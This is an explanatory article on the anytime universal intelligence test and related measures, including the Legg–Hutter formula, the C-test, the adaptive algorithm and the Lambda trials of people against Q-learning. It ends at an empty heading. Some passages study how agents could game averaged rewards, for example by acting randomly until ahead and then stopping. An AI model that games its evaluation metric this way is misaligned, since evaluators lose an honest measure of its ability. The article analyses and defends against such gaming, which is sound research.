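# Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test

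## Legg and Hutter's measure and the earlier tests

The anytime universal intelligence test measures the intelligence of any agent, which can be a person, an animal, a computer program or a group. It adapts its tasks to the agent's level and speed. An examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed it in *Measuring universal intelligence* because no existing test worked across such different subjects. IQ tests are designed for humans, and comparative psychologists write separate tests for separate species. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, measures likeness to humans and gives no score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a formula three years earlier that came closest to a common measure, but nobody could compute it.

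### Agents, environments and rewards

The formula and the 2010 test both use the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The agent faces an environment, a task that runs in steps. At each step the environment gives the agent a reward (a number) and an observation, the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with the next reward and observation.

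Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate this with a chimpanzee and three buttons. In each round, a ball appears at random in one of three cells. If the chimpanzee presses the button for that cell, it gets a banana, a reward of 1; otherwise it gets nothing, a reward of 0. A chimpanzee that has worked out the rule earns a banana every time, while one that always presses the first button earns one about a third of the time. In the formal version, the environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward and observation, given everything that has happened so far. The agent, whatever it is made of, is a similar rule that assigns a probability to each possible action.

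An experimenter cannot explain a goal to a rat, and Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that a tester cannot count on a machine understanding one either, so rewards take the place of instructions. They also noted a drawback of this approach, which is that an agent may do poorly because it could not solve the task, or only because it never found out what the task was.

### Measuring simplicity

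A test that draws on many environments needs a way to measure their simplicity. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal computer, meaning it can run anything any other computer can run. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while an irregular string of the same length generally needs a program about as long as itself. Switching to another reference machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two.

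No program can compute K in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an object, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. Leonid Levin's substitute, Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time, counted in computation steps, to its length. This makes the search finite, because after finding a program whose total is 20, the searcher can discard any other program that has run for more than 2^20 steps.

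The universal distribution gives an object of complexity K the weight 2^(−K). Each extra bit in an object's shortest program halves its weight, so simpler objects count more. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The definition uses machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

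### The C-test and a 960-line program

In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo used Kt to build an intelligence test for people, the C-test. Its items look like ordinary IQ questions. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12. It alternates between two series, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other going forwards through every second letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. Hernández-Orallo kept only series that no other pattern of similar complexity would fit, which made the answers less subjective and less dependent on the choice of reference machine.

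The C-test was attractive because the difficulty of each item was calculated rather than based on how many people got it wrong, so in principle the same scale could be used for subjects other than people. The items ranged in complexity from 7 to 14. Items below 7 looked trivial, and the test's designers found those above 14 very hard. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) report in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that when people took the C-test alongside IQ tests, the two sets of results correlated strongly. They give no coefficient, call the experiment amateur, and add that many difficult tasks correlate with IQ.

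*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a third-year undergraduate project, a program of about 960 lines of Perl code with a list of 25,143 words. The program handled two kinds of question, filling in the missing letter or number of a series and finding a prefix or suffix that completes several words. It tried a stock of patterns on each series, such as arithmetic and geometric progressions, squares, cubes and Fibonacci numbers. Sanghi and Dowe credited it with the score of a random guess on all other questions. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests.

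The C-test fared no better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the program solved some high-complexity items and could score slightly better than people overall, and they write that their research plan was "hit by a fatal torpedo". The result did not undermine the test's measure of complexity, but it showed that solving hard items does not imply being intelligent. Skill at completing series goes along with many other skills in people but need not do so in a program, and a test with only one kind of item cannot detect the difference.

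Legg and Hutter made the related complaint that the C-test was static. The subject looks at a finished pattern and never has to act, whereas success in the real world, they wrote, takes "more than an insightful spectator". Their own measure in effect extends the C-test's idea to environments that respond to the subject's actions.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

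Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the universal distribution. The score is thus expected reward, summed over all tasks that a computer could run, with simple tasks counting most.

An environment goes on forever, so its total reward could be infinite. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1. The chimpanzee's task fails this condition because the bananas never run out. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt the task for a robot, with the same buttons, so that a correct press gives a reward of 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. A robot that always matches the ball has V = 1, and one that always presses the first button has V = 1/3.

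The measure ranks some simple cases in a sensible order. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one rather complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation scores higher, since it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal distribution.

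### Obstacles to giving the test

Legg and Hutter said explicitly that their measure was a definition, not a practical test. K is uncomputable, there are infinitely many environments, and each runs for infinitely many steps. They suggested sampling environments and replacing K with something like Kt. A practical test would also need a limit on the number of steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that these changes would still not be enough.

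One problem is that a very short program can still compute for years between an action and the next observation, so even a ten-step test might never finish. Kt does not solve this as it stands, because it counts the time needed to produce a finite output, and an environment keeps producing output indefinitely. Many environments are also useless for telling agents apart. For example, "Always output the same observation and reward" is a very short program, so it carries a large weight on many reference machines, but every agent gets the same score in it.

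A deeper problem is that the weighting lets a few simple environments dominate the score. By Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate, the 16 or so environments of complexity 4 or less would carry about 95% of the total weight. The figure is schematic. Fifteen environments with four-bit programs would take up 15/16 of the available weight, or 94%, and a machine whose shortest working programs are longer would move the threshold but not remove the imbalance. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a paper on other ways of comparing such agents, puts the threshold at 100 bits and observes that almost all environments are more complex than that, yet those below it almost completely determine the score.

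Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that solves every task below 20 bits of complexity and none above could outscore one that does reasonably well at every level, though it is far from obvious that the first agent is more intelligent. A brilliant agent that is careless with trivial tasks would also score badly.

### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine matters little for K, because the values from two machines can differ by at most a fixed amount. But in the Legg–Hutter sum, a difference of c bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c, and different weights can reverse the order of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

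Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), showed how strongly the measure can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any environment, there is a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, and every other environment's program is its ordinary one with a long run of zeros in front. The chosen environment then has weight 1/2, and the total weight of the others can be made arbitrarily small. An agent's universal intelligence is then approximately half its score in that one environment.

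Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, took this further and proved negative results about Hutter's own theory. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine, and they asked what happens when the machines differ. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent conforms and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An AIXI built on a reference machine that gives this environment a large weight will conform for as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. It expects that deviating would probably end its reward, and it never gets evidence against this while it conforms, because it sees the same things whether or not deviation would be punished. Leike and Hutter call the prior defined by such a machine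 a dogmatic prior.

An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores as close as you like to the minimum on the original intelligence measure. An unmodified AIXI can also score near zero if the measure uses a different machine, one that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first move for ever and rewards every other first move for ever. And for any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, some machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

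The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, so one could still argue that a natural machine would give sensible scores. Legg and Joel Veness had already argued this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they conceded that problematic machines exist but got plausible rankings from the first simple one they tried. The difficulty is defining "natural". One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but somebody then has to choose the standard. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) records no consensus on one, and Markus Müller tried to derive the choice mathematically but failed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats the measure's dependence on the choice of machine as a defect and a reason to seek another measure. In an actual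 test, therefore, a score is meaningful only together with the machine, or the class of environments, that produced it.

### Hibbard's minimum complexity

Hibbard also proposed leaving out the simple environments to address the problems with both the weighting and the reference machine. In a longer version of the same paper, Hibbard (2008) replaces Turing machines with finite-state machines and counts only those with between L and H states. The lower limit, L, stops a handful of tiny environments from determining the score. The upper limit, H, makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink towards zero and complex environments can count for more than simple ones.

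This stems from a disagreement about Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments heavily so that agents that prefer simple hypotheses will earn more reward on average. Hibbard objects that the razor applies to answers, whereas the environments in a test are questions. Longer programs are harder questions and should arguably count for more.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe granted that setting a minimum complexity L for environments would make the measure depend less on the reference machine, but they rejected the idea for three reasons. It is unclear how to choose L. Agents usually need longer to explore large environments before their scores become reliable. And without simple environments, the test cannot measure subjects of low intelligence, which seems the most serious objection because a universal test has to work for them too.

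High complexity does not guarantee difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two possible actions, where one sequence of n actions leads to a complicated region and every other sequence leads to a trivial one. The environment's Kolmogorov complexity is high, but an agent acting at random finds the complicated region with probability only 1/2^n, and otherwise the task looks easy. Their test therefore adjusts the complexity of the environments to the agent's performance as it runs, rather than fixing a level in advance.

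## How the 2010 anytime test works

Matching complexity to the agent helps only if every environment responds quickly, reacts to what the agent does, and gives rewards on the same scale as the others. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't guarantee any of these properties, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe changed which environments a test may use and how it adds up rewards, and then wrote the adaptive algorithm.

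### Slow environments and Ktmax

To keep out short programs that take years to respond, the 2010 test replaces K with a measure called Ktmax:

Ktmax(μ, n) = the minimum, over all programs p that produce environment μ, of [length of p + log₂(longest response time of p in the first n steps)]

The response time is the number of computation steps between the agent's action and the next reward and observation. A 10-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 steps has a total of 10 + log₂(1,024) = 20, which is the environment's Ktmax if no other program for it has a lower total. An environment's weight is now 2^(−Ktmax), so doubling its slowest response time halves its weight.

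Ktmax covers only the first n steps because some environments keep getting slower indefinitely. For example, if an environment's i-th output depends on whether i is prime, its response time has no maximum over an infinite run, but it does have one over the first n steps. The limit also makes Ktmax computable.

Even a computable measure of complexity can take a lot of computation. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would do this work in advance and store a pool of environments with known complexities. Legg and Veness avoided it in their test by drawing programs at random and discarding any that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stayed within this limit. But Legg and Veness know only the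 length of one program for each environment, not the environment's complexity, which an adaptive test needs to choose the next task.

### Reward-sensitive environments

A fast environment is still useless for testing if the agent's actions don't affect its reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought it too restrictive to solve this by using only ergodic environments, in which an agent can get from any situation to any other and so recover from every mistake. They reasoned that many real situations offer no second chance, and that an agent that always gets one has less reason to think ahead.

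Hernández-Orallo and Dowe required a weaker condition, which they call reward sensitivity. Whatever the agent has done so far, there must be two sequences of further actions, of the same length and no longer than n, that lead to different total rewards. The agent may make a mistake it can't undo, but its later choices can still affect its rewards.

This rules out environments that always give the same reward. It also rules out one that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterwards, which Legg and Hutter's definition allows. Draughts fails too, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. The game would pass if a loss after 45 moves scored better than a loss after 25.

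### Balanced environments

In Legg and Hutter's setting, rewards are never negative, so even a random agent's total tends to grow as the test goes on. Dividing by the number of steps would correct for this, but they also cap the total reward at 1, so no agent could average more than 0.001 over 1,000 steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dropped the cap, let each reward range from −1 to 1, and scored the average reward per step. They also required every environment to be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected average reward of 0.

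Their Example 4 changes the three-button task by putting a white ball and a black ball in two of the three cells. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, pressing the one for the black ball's cell earns −1, and pressing the one for the empty cell earns 0. The environment picks one of four arrangements at random each time:

| Arrangement (cells 1, 2, 3) | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
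|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 earns an average reward of 1/2, and one that always presses button 2 or button 3 averages −1/4. A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that follows the white ball earns 1 every time. In this example, −1, 0 and 1 stand for no bananas, one banana and two bananas, so a negative reward need not be a punishment.

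Legg and Veness adopted the zero baseline with a simpler method. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, the first bit of each randomly drawn program determines whether all its rewards change sign. A random agent therefore averages 0 across all programs, although its average in a single environment can still be above 0.

### Quitting while ahead

Averaging creates a new problem when agents can choose how fast to act. Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, describes students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can. One gets 10 out of 15 right, another 4 out of 5, and a third guesses at 5,000 exercises and gets 50 right. The guesser has the highest total but an average of only 1%. Averaging therefore seems fairer than totaling, but it would let a student guess quickly until the results look good and then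 stop.

An agent can get a positive average reward in a balanced environment without learning anything, by acting fast and at random until its average is positive and then doing nothing. If the only possible rewards are −1 and 1, its expected final average is about 0.58.

The remedy, Definition 16 in the 2010 paper, is an average with "diminishing history". It counts only the first n* rewards, where

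n* = n × (time of the last action ÷ time allowed), rounded down

and n is the number of steps the agent completed. Suppose an agent acts ten times in the first two seconds of a ten-second environment and then stops. Here n* is 10 × 2/10 = 2, so only its first two rewards count, and the later ones that persuaded it to stop do not. An agent that keeps acting until the end loses little.

Hernández-Orallo proved that under this rule no stopping strategy gives a random agent a positive score in the long run. Agents can still gain by timing their actions in other ways, such as slowing down after a good result. He compared several ways of adding up rewards on twelve criteria, and this rule met all except the one about preventing such manipulation of time. He also proved that no timing strategy is best in every balanced environment, and concluded that a test has to accept timing as part of an agent's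 behaviour.

### The adaptive algorithm

An examiner still has to decide how complex the environments should be and how long each should last. A capable agent needs a few complex environments with plenty of time, while a weaker one needs many simple ones. Even if the examiner guessed the right settings for each agent, the scores would not be comparable because the settings would differ.

Psychologists have a solution in computerized adaptive testing, in which a program chooses each question according to the previous answers. Such tests usually start at medium difficulty, which the designers know from earlier examinees. The anytime test assumes nothing about its subject, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start with the simplest tasks and the shortest times. Their main algorithm, Definition 18, works as follows:

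1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time allowance to 1 microsecond.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the agent has not seen before and whose complexity is at most 1 below the current level and not above it. If there are none left, raise the level by 1 and try again.
3. Let the agent interact with the environment until the time runs out, and record its average reward.
4. Multiply the complexity level by (1 + reward/2), using the average from step 3.
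5. Multiply the time allowance by 1.5 and return to step 2.

Whenever the examiner stops the test, the score is the mean of the recorded rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare the procedure to a random collection of video games, in which players get a short time on easy games and longer on harder ones.

A perfect reward of 1 raises the complexity level by half, a reward of −1 halves it, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The time allowance grows whatever the agent does, so even a very slow agent will eventually be able to act. The test never repeats an environment, so an agent can't do well by memorising one.

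An agent that always earns 1 needs eight environments to get from level 1 to above level 20, and one that always earns 0.2 needs 32. In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera criticises a slower scheme that raises complexity one unit at a time. He imagines people having to complete every maze suitable for donkeys before they reach any that challenge them. Definition 18 reduces the time spent on environments that are too easy, but only for agents that earn high rewards.

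Making the change in complexity proportional to the reward also discourages cheating. If any negative reward lowered the level as much as a perfect reward raised it, an agent could alternate between rewards of 1 and −0.01, stay among the easiest tasks and average about 0.5. Under Definition 18, a reward of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5, and the agent needs a reward of −2/3 to bring it back down. An agent that alternates between these two rewards averages only about 0.17.

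### A ten-minute test

The time allowance follows a fixed schedule, so the number of environments depends only on the length of the test. In ten minutes, any agent completes 48 environments. The first 35 last less than a second each, and about 3 seconds in total, so an agent that needs a second for each action cannot act in any of them and scores 0 in them. Even if it plays the other 13 perfectly, its score is 13/48, or 0.27. An agent that made the same choices a million times faster could score 1.

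The diminishing-history average would lower the limit slightly further. The 36th environment lasts 1.46 seconds, which leaves time for one action after one second. The formula gives n* = 1 × 1/1.46, which rounds down to 0. That action therefore does not count, and the limit becomes 12/48, or 0.25.

The last completed environment takes about 189 seconds, nearly a third of the test, but counts no more towards the score than the one that lasted a microsecond. Even a full day allows only 60 environments, and the one-second agent would need about seven weeks before perfect play could bring its score to 0.5.

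Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow the examiner to change the starting values if the examiner knows something about the agent. Starting at one second would give 14 environments in ten minutes, and the agent could act in all of them. But its score would not be comparable with that of an agent whose test started at a microsecond.

### Speed as part of intelligence

The low score is partly intentional, because Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted speed to count. If time did not matter, a program that tried every possibility could pass as intelligent however long it took, and building an intelligent system would look easier than it is. They also considered giving every agent the same fixed time for each action, but no single interval suits all agents, and fast ones would waste time waiting.

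Insa Cabrera argues against counting physical time. If two machines solve a problem by the same brute-force method, the one with faster hardware finishes first but is no more intelligent. He would instead measure how many interactions an agent needs to learn a task. This removes the advantage of faster hardware, but it also ignores how much an agent computes between actions, which is why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe included time.

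Definition 19 gives a version of the test that ignores speed by counting steps instead of time. The allowance starts at one step and grows by half with each environment, rounded up, so the environments last 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 steps and so on. In ten minutes, the one-second agent would complete 12 environments and could act in all of them, so perfect play would score 1. However, slower agents take longer to test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving both versions, since an agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the step-based one is probably intelligent but slow.

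In both versions, the environment stays the same while the agent thinks. *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (2013) proposes a measure in which the environment can change at any step of the agent's computation, so thinking slowly can reduce the agent's reward within the task.

### What the score measures

The complexity level determines which tasks the agent gets but is not part of the score. This is a problem because of step 4 of the algorithm. Suppose an agent does well up to a certain complexity and badly above it. The level rises after good results and falls after bad ones, so it settles near the agent's limit, where good and bad results roughly cancel out. An agent with a limit of 10 bits and one with a limit of 1,000 bits would then both earn small average rewards.

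An agent's average reward at a steady level is small and depends on how much its rewards vary. An agent can keep its level steady by always getting 0, which averages 0, or by alternating between 0.8 and −0.57, which averages 0.11. The highest possible average at a steady level is about 0.26, which an agent gets by earning 1 in 63% of environments and −1 in the rest. These figures are the same at every level.

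The more capable agent gets some credit for reaching a higher level, because it has to earn positive rewards to get there. Under the update rule, moving from level 10 to level 1,000 takes at least 9.2 in extra reward. Divided among the 48 environments of a ten-minute test, this is a lead of about 0.19. In a year-long test, which has 74 environments, the lead falls to about 0.12. More time therefore brings the two scores closer together, although an anytime test is meant to give a better assessment the longer it runs.

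An earlier, non-adaptive version of the test gave more credit for rewards in complex environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found it hard to justify any particular formula for this and dropped it from the adaptive version, which gives the agent more time as the test goes on. The adaptive version's score, given in Definition 18, is the mean reward, which reflects the level the agent reached only indirectly. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) instead describes the result as an aggregation of "how far an agent can reach" in complexity and speed, which would be a sensible score.

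One possible answer in the 2010 paper is that agents may have no fixed limit. Very complex environments still contain simple patterns. For example, an environment might behave like one simple environment if the agent's first action is *a* and like another if it is anything else. Its complexity is roughly the sum of their complexities, but the agent only has to deal with one of them. If this is typical, an agent slightly better than random will keep earning slightly more than 0 at any complexity, and its score will converge to a positive value.

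This hypothesis matters a great deal. The test never repeats an environment, and only finitely many environments fall below any given complexity, so in an endless test the complexity level rises without limit for every agent, including a random one. If rewards disappeared in very complex environments, every agent's score would tend to 0.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not prove that this does not happen. They argue that an agent exploring a huge environment at random comes across a given smaller one about as often as the universal distribution would select it. They say that whether this holds for Ktmax is still "to be confirmed", and in slides about the paper they write that convergence "should be shown theoretically or experimentally". Even if the argument is right, the long-run score would again depend mostly on very simple patterns, which was one of their objections to the Legg–Hutter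 measure. A positive limit would also not guarantee that more intelligent agents score higher.

Insa Cabrera raises a separate problem with stopping early. Two agents might both score 0.47 after the same number of environments, though one's score is stable and the other's still fluctuates. He argues they are not necessarily equally intelligent, and suggests also reporting the variance of the results.

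Hernández-Orallo later returned to the way the C-test was scored, which gives direct credit for difficulty. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), he proposes averaging an agent's results at each level of difficulty and adding up the averages, with harder levels counting at least as much as easier ones. If all levels count equally, an agent that succeeds up to difficulty 20 scores twice as much as one that succeeds up to 10. He also bases difficulty on the complexity of the simplest acceptable solution, because a very complex environment may need only a simple strategy.

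## The trials on people and learning programs

In their 2010 paper, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set conditions for environments but did not choose particular ones. Hernández-Orallo proposed a suitable family, the Lambda environment class, the same year. In 2011 he and his colleagues used a simplified version to test a few programs and then 20 people. The people scored no better than Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that the team did not consider very intelligent.

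### The Lambda class

A Lambda environment is a set of cells joined by numbered arrows. An agent moves by choosing a numbered action and following the arrow with the same number. Action 0 keeps it where it is. Two objects, Good and Evil, also move between the cells. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it visits, and Evil leaves a negative one. The agent collects the reward in the cell it occupies.

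Good and Evil run the same program from different random starting cells. An agent moving at random therefore gains as much from Good as it loses to Evil, which makes the environment balanced. The agent can reach every cell from any other, so it can always affect its rewards.

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) explain why they did not use an ordinary grid in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. Humans and many other animals have an inborn sense of direction that would help them on a grid, and blind people might be at a disadvantage. A programmer could also build in rules about distance that would raise a program's score without making it more intelligent.

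In the full design, Good and Evil can follow any computable rule and react to other agents, but in the prototype they only repeat a fixed list of actions. With the list 203210200, for example, Good takes action 2, stays still for a step, takes action 3 and so on, then starts again after the ninth action. Rewards last for one step, so to do well the agent must predict Good's next move and arrive in the same cell at the same moment.

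### The trial on programs

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, compared four agents. One moved at random. A "trivial follower" moved to Good's current cell if that cell was next to its own, and otherwise moved at random while trying to avoid Evil. An "oracle" had access to Good's next position and moved there if it could.

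The fourth agent was Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. A state here is the arrangement of Good, Evil and the agent among the cells. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the action it took 5% of the way towards a target. The target is the reward it received plus 0.35 times its best estimate for the new state.

In one world with 8 cells and the pattern 203210200, the average rewards after 10,000 steps were:

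| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random | 0 |
| Trivial follower | near 0.5 |
| Q-learning | about 0.625 |
| Oracle | about 0.83 |

The oracle fell short of 1 partly because it looked only one step ahead. The team then generated 300 worlds with 3, 6 or 9 cells. Q-learning again overtook the follower, but slowly, especially in larger worlds.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated a world's complexity by compressing a written description of it with the program gzip and multiplying the compressed length by the length of the movement pattern. Only Q-learning's reward fell clearly as complexity rose. They concluded that the theory captures the essence of task complexity.

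The evidence for this is thin, because Q-learning was the only agent that learned anything. Q-learning's table also records where Good is but not how far Good is through its pattern. The patterns averaged about 100 actions, so the same arrangement of cells could recur many times, followed by different moves. Q-learning may have struggled with complex worlds mainly because its table cannot represent long patterns.

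### Twenty people against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, recruited 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department, including PhD students, researchers and teaching staff. Each person played seven worlds, which ranged from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps. The full set took 350 steps, or roughly 20 minutes. Q-learning played the same worlds separately, and Good and Evil made the same movements as they had for the people.

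People saw the cells as coloured squares and clicked on the one they wanted to move to. An upward arrow in a green circle meant a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle meant a negative one. Good and Evil had neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil. The instructions told people which symbol represented them and that they should collect positive rewards, but did not mention Good and Evil.

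Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference was not statistically significant (P = .506), and neither was the effect of the number of cells (P = .877). The paper gives no scores for the follower or the oracle in these short worlds, so it is unclear how much higher anyone could have scored.

Complexity, which the team now measured as the compressed length of the movement pattern alone, did correlate with reward, at −.257 for people and −.444 for Q-learning. It accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% in Q-learning's. The correlation was significant for Q-learning at all seven world sizes, but for people at only two.

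The trial did not test the adaptive algorithm of 2010. The prototype differed from the full design in several ways:

| | Full design | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of tasks | adapts to the agent's rewards | same seven world sizes for everyone |
| Time | each environment has a time limit | each world has a fixed number of steps |
| Good and Evil | any computable behaviour, can react | fixed pattern, repeated |
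| What the agent sees | part of the environment | every cell |
| Measure of complexity | Ktmax | compressed length of the pattern |

### Why people did no better

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as a sign that the test was not general enough, rather than as evidence that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They discussed several possible reasons.

The prototype may have favoured Q-learning. The team had chosen Q-learning's two parameters, the 5% and the 0.35, by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each. Those sessions lasted 10,000 steps, but the worlds in the trial lasted at most 80, so it is unclear how much the tuning helped. The worlds themselves probably helped more, because they were small and fully visible and had simple patterns, which suits a program that fills in a table.

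People also had to work out what the task was, a drawback of using rewards in place of instructions that Legg and Hutter had warned about. Insa Cabrera reports in his thesis that most of them understood how the exercises worked only about halfway through the test, and until then had acted mostly at random. By that point the patterns were getting longer, and people found them hard to memorise. They also said the colours of the cells distracted them. Q-learning didn't have to work out the task, because its programmers had already defined the states and programmed it to maximise reward.

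The team also suggested that the sample might be too small. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for Q-learning's lead of about −0.05 to 0.09, so testing more people of the same kind would be unlikely to reveal a large human advantage on these tasks. Longer and more complex worlds might reveal one, but the team doubted it because people already struggled with the hardest patterns and Q-learning improves with more steps.

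The team's preferred explanation was that the test used the wrong distribution of tasks. The universal distribution favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction extremely unlikely. People are good at building on earlier knowledge, but nothing learned in one world helped much in the next. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the worlds had "a simple random pattern structure", which suits algorithms better than people.

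The patterns were simple. After each action, the generator ended the pattern with a probability of 1/3 in the 3-cell world and 1/9 in the 9-cell world, so in about one world in five, Good and Evil would repeat a single action. The generator only roughly approximated the universal distribution, so the trial is weak evidence against the distribution itself.

The result shows that a test can work for each kind of agent separately without putting them on a common scale. More complex patterns lowered the scores of both people and Q-learning, as the theory predicts, but their total scores did not reflect any difference in intelligence. The same problem had arisen with the 960-line program that passed IQ tests.

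### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

The test needed a better distribution of tasks if the existing one was at fault. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues argued that intelligence evolved among other living beings, whereas a randomly generated environment almost never contains another capable agent. They cited research in which chimpanzees and human children were similarly skilled at dealing with physical objects, but the children did better at social tasks.

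Their proposal, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, fills environments with agents that have survived a kind of selection. It starts with an environment μ and m agents, all drawn independently from universal distributions:

p(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(−K(μ)) × 2^(−K(π₁)) × … × 2^(−K(πₘ))

The agents then act in the environment and collect rewards. At each step, an agent whose average reward so far is R dies with probability

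d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

where δ and ε are small constants. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent averaging 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one averaging −1 has an 11% chance. A new agent replaces each one that dies. The environment itself also has a small chance of being swapped for another, so that agents survive by adapting to one another and not by specialising in a single world. After many steps, successful agents are more common than they were at the start.

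There is no reproduction, inheritance or mutation, so capable agents can only appear among the randomly drawn newcomers. This could take an extremely long time, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the distribution is uncomputable, or intractable if Kt replaces K. The distribution also depends on arbitrary choices, including the reference machines, the number of agents and the number of steps.

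They suggest approximating it with existing programs. A tester would put a group of agents into various environments and keep the best scorers as the population for the next level. They concede that a highly intelligent agent might do badly among simple ones, and would give it another chance at a higher level.

### Adding other agents

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo tested the effect of other agents' presence in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012). They used 100 nine-cell Lambda worlds and six agents: the random agent, the follower, the oracle, Q-learning, and two similar algorithms, SARSA and QV-learning. Agents in the same cell shared its reward.

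On their own, the three learners came close to the follower's score of just over 0.5 after 10,000 steps. When all six agents competed in the same world, the learners did no better than the random agent, while the follower and the oracle still earned good rewards. Removing those two strong competitors barely helped the learners, whose averages stayed below 0.02. With the random agent gone too, Q-learning and SARSA got close to 0.2, but only after 100,000 steps.

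The cause was the size of their tables. With one agent in a nine-cell world, there are up to 648 arrangements of Good, Evil and the agent. With six agents there are about 38 million, so a learner that takes 10,000 steps will hardly ever see the same arrangement twice.

The learners still did poorly when rewards were pooled, because each agent received the group's average and could not easily tell whether its own action had helped. When two Q-learning agents played as a team against two SARSA agents, one member of each team typically averaged about 0.13 and the other close to 0.

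Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would cope with such worlds, and that repeating the human trial there might reveal the real difference between people and these programs. It might, but a higher human score would not necessarily demonstrate social intelligence. In an earlier experiment, Insa-Cabrera had put several agents in the same world and given each the full reward. Q-learning's performance dropped even though the other agents took none of its reward. A version of Q-learning that ignored them would have kept its table small and avoided the problem.

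The extra agents also unbalanced the environments. A random agent now tended to score below 0 because its competitors took most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) returned to the question of what such environments need to work as tests.

### Legg and Veness's alternative

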